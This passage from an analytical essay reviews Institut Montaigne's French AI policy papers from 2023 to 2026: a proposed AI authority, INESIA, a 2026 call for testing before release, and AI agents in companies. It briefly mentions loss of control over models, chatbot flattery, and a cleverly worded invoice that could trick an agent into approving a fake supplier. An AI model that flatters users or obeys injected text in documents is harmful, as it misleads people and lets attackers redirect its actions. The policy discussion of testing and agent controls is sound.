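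Despite wide consultation and the institute's review, both publications contain errors, though neither error affects the argument. The 2024 summary states that GPT-4 has a higher IQ than 80% to 99% of the population, but those figures compare it with people who sat an American graduate admissions test. The 2023 note puts the budget of a European research partnership at €2,600 billion, which is about as much as France's yearly GDP and presumably a slip for €2.6 billion.

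The proposal is also a fair test of the institute's independence from its members. The authority would have supervised Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all fee-paying members. Rignell wrote that help with compliance would give French companies a financial and regulatory advantage over large foreign ones. Other members, including Deloitte, KPMG, Mazars and PwC, could expect new business from AI audits, for which he predicted a significant market. So the note suggests that the American firms had no veto, but it does not show that the institute would oppose an interest most of its members share.

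### What France created instead

On 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris AI summit, the government inaugurated INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. According to LNE (2025), it brings together LNE itself, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, and PEReN, the state's technical unit for digital regulation. The DGE and the prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) lead it.

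| | Proposed centre | Proposed authority | INESIA at its launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of an existing body, possibly LNE | Independent authority created by law | Grouping of four existing bodies, led by two government departments |
| Staff | At least 10 for the sandbox and company support, 40 to 50 for testing | Taken over from the centre | No figure in LNE's announcement |
| Budget | Permanent funding, no total given | Taken over from the centre | Support from the France 2030 investment plan, no amount in LNE's announcement |
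| Members | LNE, with researchers from Inria, CNRS and CEA | A single body | ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN |
| Power to regulate | None | Direct supervision of general-purpose AI | None listed; supports regulation |

INESIA looks like Rignell's centre without the promised second step. It tests models, works on securing advanced ones, and belongs to the international network he wanted France to join. But it lacks the independence he asked for. The DGE, one of its two leaders, is also responsible for promoting French industry, which gives it the mixed motives he warned about.

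The note may have helped to bring this about, since Rignell had publicly called for such a body a year earlier, named LNE as its base and consulted an official at the DGE. But France had also signed the agreement on testing, other countries had already set up institutes, and the French government, about to host a summit, had an obvious reason to follow them. LNE's announcement does not mention Institut Montaigne. Rignell was early and largely right about what France would do, but nobody has shown that he caused it. His influence on the AI Act is no easier to establish. According to his 2023 note, France had put general-purpose AI into the draft before he wrote. The agreement of December 2023 then imposed risk management only on the largest models, which was less than he had wanted.

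### The case against a new regulator

European law has weakened the argument for a French authority. The AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission began doing so in 2026. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it ordered leading developers to supply information on security, safety and copyright. A French regulator would check the same models under the same law. Rignell knew that the Commission would have this role, but said little about how the two would divide the work beyond sharing information. INESIA therefore remains, under the missions it received at its launch, a source of tests and technical advice rather than a regulator.

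France also already has the CNIL for personal data, ANSSI for cybersecurity and Arcom for online content, and each would keep its powers. In 2025 the Cour des comptes found that the management of AI policy was still complex, and that by the middle of that year the state had used only 35% of the AI money planned for 2023 to 2025. A new authority would compete for the same few specialists and would not obviously help.

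The authority would pay French companies' compliance costs and give them an advantage over foreign rivals, but it would also decide whether both had obeyed the law. Foreign companies would therefore have good reason to doubt its fairness. An independent laboratory with guaranteed funding and the right to publish its findings, but no power to punish, would have addressed Rignell's best argument at a lower cost.

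### The 2026 call for testing before release

The question of who should test AI came up again in November 2026. In February the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had asked the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), the government's advisory council, to form a commission on generative AI and human vulnerability. The psychiatrists Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard and the AI researcher Serena Villata chaired it. According to CIANum's *Protéger sans empêcher*, the commission's nine members held 55 hearings. They worried about people who hand over too much of their thinking to chatbots or become emotionally dependent on them, and about fake sexual images, most of which target women. They also reported that 16% of French people had used generative AI to help decide their vote in that year's municipal elections.

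The commission made 18 recommendations. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reported that one would allow consumer generative AI onto the market only after experts from several disciplines had assessed its risks. Another would strictly limit flattery and excessive imitation of human behaviour in the design of these systems.

The commission's proposal goes further than Rignell's on one point, because he wanted the state to test models before release but did not make release depend on the result. The commission also wants to measure different things. Rignell's testers would have looked for loss of control and for help with weapons and hacking, which engineers and security specialists can examine in a laboratory before release. Dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop and varies from person to person, so assessing it before release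 would require some trials with users. INESIA's four members, however, are mainly technical bodies. France would probably also need the EU's agreement, because the AI Act sets common conditions for selling AI across the single market.

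## Infrastructure, sovereignty and AI in companies, 2025 to 2026

After the 2024 note on an AI authority, the institute's digital work turned from what AI models might do to who controls the technology. A report in March 2025 covered data centres, supercomputers and networks. An article in January 2026 discussed whether the EU would act on its new commitment to digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or firm to choose, replace and control the technology it depends on. An action note in June 2026 applied the idea to companies that use AI.

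### The 2025 plan for infrastructure

Institut Montaigne's *Infrastructures numériques* (2025) came out a month after the Paris AI summit, which produced investment pledges of €109 billion for France and €200 billion for the EU. In the foreword, Marie-Pierre de Bailliencourt, the institute's director, complained that France wavers between giving up on technologies, regulating them and wanting sovereignty over the whole chain. The institute wanted the country to concentrate on its strengths: cheap low-carbon electricity, good engineers, 5G networks and edge computing, the processing of data close to where it is produced, such as in a factory or hospital. American and Chinese companies already dominate the cloud, but the institute thought edge computing was still open to competitors.

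Computing power was the most urgent shortage. Two public supercomputers, Jupiter and Alice Recoque, were due to bring Europe's share of world capacity to 19% in 2026, but without further investment that share could fall to 5% by 2030. Private European companies had about a tenth as many AI chips as American companies.

The most concrete of the nine recommendations was to start building six more exaflop supercomputers in France, each able to perform a billion billion calculations per second. Others were to create a French and European service combining cloud, networks, edge computing and connected devices, and to speed up permits at 35 sites prepared for data centres. The rest covered electricity planning, training, industrial 5G, land and submarine cables, and simpler EU rules to help telecoms companies merge in Europe, which had 60 operators compared with four in the United States.

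The diagnosis of the electricity grid is the most useful part, because it identifies a rule the government could change. Connections go to whoever applies first, so speculators can reserve capacity for data centres they do not intend to build. The promise to concentrate on priority uses is less convincing, because the list runs from military intelligence to card payments and high-frequency trading, and the institute also held that sovereignty over critical uses requires control of all the infrastructure they depend on. Its forecast that edge computing could handle 75% of the world's data comes from a speech in 2019, before generative AI created huge demand for large data centres.

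### The "implementation test"

François Chimits and Jeanne Lebaudy of the institute's Europe programme and Luna Vauchelle of its technology staff wrote the January 2026 article *Toward European Digital Sovereignty*. It begins by noting that in October 2025 the EU's heads of government endorsed a "sovereign digital transition", a term Brussels had long avoided. The article's "implementation test" is whether governments will now agree on the instruments and on who bears the cost.

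Part of the test is enforcing existing law, and here the Commission had made a start. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. New measures were doing worse, and the article picks out three that had stalled:

- **Cloud certification (EUCS):** France wanted security criteria that would in practice exclude the big American providers, since American law can reach data they hold in Europe. The Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Ireland worked to weaken the criteria. The countries most exposed to Russian and Chinese cyberattacks consider American protection essential.
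- **The Digital Networks Act:** the Commission kept postponing this reform of telecoms rules because states wanted to keep their powers, especially over radio frequencies.
- **The "28th regime":** this common legal framework would help innovative companies grow across the EU, but it too met persistent resistance.

The authors accept that European alternatives may at first cost more and work less well, but they want Europe to pay for them anyway. They do not estimate the cost, which is a serious gap because, by their own account, the governments already agree on the problem and disagree about the price.

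### AI in companies: three pitfalls

Charleyne Biondi wrote Institut Montaigne's *IA en entreprise* (2026) as main author, with de Bailliencourt and Stephen Shibel as co-authors. Biondi holds a doctorate in political theory from Columbia University and leads research on AI adoption at the rating agency Moody's. Shibel is the institute's resident expert on innovation and technology and helps organisations change how they work.

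The paper thanks 46 people for interviews. All but one work for organisations on the institute's member list, and none are from a ministry, a trade union or a university. In the 2024 note on an AI authority, 17 of the 46 people thanked for interviews worked for member organisations.

Biondi and her co-authors think French companies' main problem is how they adopt AI rather than how fast. They describe three pitfalls, each of which makes the next more likely. The first is strategic delay. A company that waits loses little productivity at first, but its competitors gain experience that it will later struggle to match. When a competitor wins a tender, or a client asks for a service the company cannot yet provide, it rushes to buy AI assistants for all its staff. This leads to the second pitfall, superficial integration, in which staff write and search faster but the company works as before.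 Ready-made products suit such a company, and over time its data and working habits adapt to one supplier. This third pitfall, captive dependence, is the hardest to notice because the company may by then be getting real results, even though the supplier sets the prices and decides how the product will develop.

Two further risks grow as companies use AI. Managers who leave a task to AI for two years may no longer be able to judge whether it does the task well. Each AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a series of actions in other software, also needs its own access rights, and few companies manage these as carefully as their employees' rights.

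### Changing the model, then the orchestrator

The note's most original argument is that this dependence lies in the orchestrator, the software layer that directs the agents and holds an organisation's processes, rules and context. French debate has concentrated on the models, where Mistral is the national champion, but Biondi and her co-authors consider the model the easiest part to replace because it keeps no memory between requests. They treat context as a separate layer, though suppliers of ready-made agents sell it together with the orchestrator.

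Suppose a wholesaler uses agents to handle invoices. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and checks that the supplier is on an approved list. It pays anything under €5,000 and refers larger invoices to a named manager. The wholesaler then finds a cheaper model and connects it to the same orchestrator. It runs a few hundred old invoices through the new model, compares the results and adjusts some instructions. The approved list, the €5,000 limit and the record of past payments stay where they were.

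A year later the supplier of the orchestrator doubles its price. To leave, the wholesaler has to move the order of the steps, the payment limits, the access rights, the company's definitions of terms such as "net amount" and the history of who approved what. If the platform can export all this in a documented format, the move is a manageable project. Otherwise the wholesaler has to reconstruct the process from memory and screenshots, test it, and probably run both systems side by side for a while, so it may decide to pay the higher price.

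The reasoning is sound and similar to what companies already know from changing accounting software. But Biondi and her co-authors give no example of a company that tried to change its orchestrator, and no figure for the cost.

### The seven recommendations

The first three recommendations are for company directors, and the other four are for the state. Directors should choose which parts of the business to transform by weighing value, feasibility and the damage an error could do, and decide explicitly who answers for each agent. They should redefine the job of middle managers, who will be responsible for work they delegate to agents. They should also train people during real projects and decide which skills the company must keep.

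**Public procurement.** Under the fourth recommendation, every public contract for AI would impose four requirements: the system must work with other products, keep auditable records, let the buyer move its data and processes elsewhere, and have its control rules written into the contract. Suppliers would then offer the same terms to private customers. This is probably the best proposal in the note, since it needs no new law and the state would benefit even if nobody copied it. But the note exaggerates the state's weight in the market. It puts public purchasing at 8% of GDP, while a footnote gives the amount as about €100 billion, which is under 4%. Both figures also cover everything the state buys, from roadworks to school meals.

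The fifth recommendation is that the state should publish dictionaries that explain its data to AI agents, along with reusable lessons from its own projects. The government's digital directorate has already opened more than 74,000 public datasets to agents.

The sixth recommendation is a tax credit that would refund part of what companies spend on organising their data, redesigning processes, supervising AI agents and training. The suggested rates are 35% for small and medium-sized firms, 25% for mid-sized ones and 15% above a certain threshold for large companies, although the recommendation's title mentions only smaller firms. To qualify, a firm would have to show that it could export its agents' logic and change supplier without rebuilding everything. The paper estimates that the credit would cost €400 million to €800 million a year once established, but does not show how it reached this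 figure.

They justify the credit by claiming that money, more than a lack of information, keeps smaller firms' use of AI superficial. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises*, found otherwise in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms. Among firms with at least 20 employees that did not use AI, 49% saw no use for it and only 9% mentioned cost. Among users, 33% lacked technical skills and 17% mentioned cost. The survey asked about the cost of subscriptions and infrastructure, so it may have missed the cost of reorganising. Still, these answers support advice and training over a general subsidy. The credit is also harder to run than it looks. It was chosen because firms could simply declare their spending, but someone would have to certify that each system was portable.

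**European suppliers.** The seventh recommendation would redirect part of France's AI strategy towards European orchestrators. It names Dust and Prisme.ai, both French, and n8n, from Berlin. Dust has raised $61.5 million and claims more than 3,000 client organisations. Investors valued n8n at $5.2 billion in May 2026. Microsoft spends over $32 billion a year on research and has about 400 million users of its office software, so even a better European product could lose to Microsoft's. The paper proposes that ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, certify agent platforms on their openness, and that public buyers use that certificate.

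Dust and n8n are European but not fully independent. The American fund Sequoia has invested in both, and Nvidia's investment arm also backs n8n. The German software company SAP bought a stake in n8n in 2026 and is building it into its own platform. SAP is a member of the institute, and a box in the note praises its products. But the recommendation would hurt Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are also members. The institute was willing to take sides between its members, as it had been in 2024.

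### Three weak numbers

The note opens with the claim that AI adoption among French companies rose from 33% to 40% in a year. The figures come from a study by Strand Partners and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which earns money when companies adopt AI. In the Banque de France survey, 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026. That survey counts experimental use and leaves out shops, banks and the smallest firms, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show how much the supposed French delay depends on how adoption is defined.

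The second number, that 95% of AI projects produced no measurable gain, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025). Challapally, Pease and colleagues, who worked in MIT's NANDA project, called their findings preliminary. They reviewed over 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses at four conferences. Biondi and her co-authors misdate this research to early 2026, and apply the 95% to projects in one passage and to organisations in another.

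Neither reading is reliable. BigDATAwire objected that the study barely explains its calculation and counts pilots without lasting profit gains as failures, even if they brought other benefits. According to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), the chart behind the claim shows that 40% of companies had successfully introduced general-purpose models. The 5% figure is for tools built for a specific task. Only 20% of companies had piloted such a tool, so about a quarter of those that tried one succeeded. The podcaster Robert Wiblin called the sample tiny and noted that press reports had overstated its size by a factor of two to three. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) observed that NANDA designs protocols for AI agents and might gain if current methods looked bad, but found no sign that the researchers had skewed the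 results.

The Banque de France survey supports a milder version of the same diagnosis. Genre and Parpais report that 31% of firms using generative AI had seen productivity gains, but only 6% called them significant. About three-quarters of firms using AI did so mainly in support functions such as administration and marketing, and 14% mainly in production. Sectors that had built AI into their core work reported gains more often. The two economists suggest that how well firms integrate AI into their work matters more than whether they adopt it, but add that this still needs confirmation.

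De Bailliencourt writes in her foreword that companies that integrate AI deeply generate five to ten times more value than those that merely automate existing tasks. The back cover instead compares this same minority with the average company, and neither passage gives a source. The closest evidence in the note is a study by the consultancy Accenture. It found that companies that had scaled up a strategic AI project were nearly three times as likely to exceed their expected return, and that those that had reinvented themselves around AI grew seven percentage points faster than those still experimenting. Neither finding measures how many times more value these companies generate, so the note gives no sound basis for relying on the "five to ten times" figure. Well-run companies may also be better both at using AI and at growing, and Accenture sells the kind of transformation it recommends.

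### How interchangeable are models?

Replacing a model loses no data, but the new model may not do the job as well. It may misread an unusual invoice or call the wrong tool, and instructions that worked with the old one may fail. A company can find this out only by testing, and according to Forrester figures that the note cites, just 38% of agents in use have full automated tests.

Biondi and her co-authors mention two technical exceptions. A company has to redo work when it switches models if it has trained the old one further on its own examples, or if it has stored its documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning and that another model generally cannot use. A more common obstacle is that many products combine the model with the orchestrator. This makes switching hardest for small firms, which most need to do it. Biondi and her co-authors acknowledge that these firms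 mostly buy such packages from large suppliers and normally depend on a single one.

In the institute's own January article, Chimits and colleagues write that Washington now demands concessions in return for access to the best American technology. If so, a French company that can choose among several American models is protected against a price rise by one supplier, but not against a decision by the American government to restrict access. To guard against that, it needs a European model good enough for the task, or one it can run on its own machines. The orchestrator matters, but the note is too quick to treat the models as a lost cause that companies can ignore.

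This also changes what the institute means by sovereignty. In 2025 it wanted end-to-end control of the infrastructure, at least for critical uses. By June 2026 Biondi and her co-authors thought it impossible to own everything and asked only that companies be able to choose and replace the critical parts. That aim is closer to what Gilles Babinet had told deputies in 2021 about weighing risks against benefits in the short term. It is also more realistic, but it works only while foreign suppliers are free to sell.

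### What became of AI safety

Milo Rignell's concern with dangerous models has almost disappeared from these texts. None of the nine recommendations from 2025 deals with testing AI. The January article presents the AI Act as a law to lighten and reports that France and Germany want to suspend some of its obligations for high-risk systems.

The June note returns to part of the subject, treating it as a matter of management. It recommends that agents have only the access they need, that a named person approve risky actions, and that the company be able to stop an agent at once. Because no human can check thousands of decisions a day, it also calls for the controls to be built into the system. These are sensible precautions against errors and intruders. But they rely on a company knowing roughly how its model behaves, and Rignell argued in 2023 that even the designers don't know this.

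The wholesaler in the example could check whether a new model reads invoices correctly, but would struggle to find out whether a cleverly worded invoice could trick the model into approving a fake supplier. A public laboratory could test that once for everyone, which would also make it easier to switch models. However, the seven recommendations give no role to INESIA or LNE.
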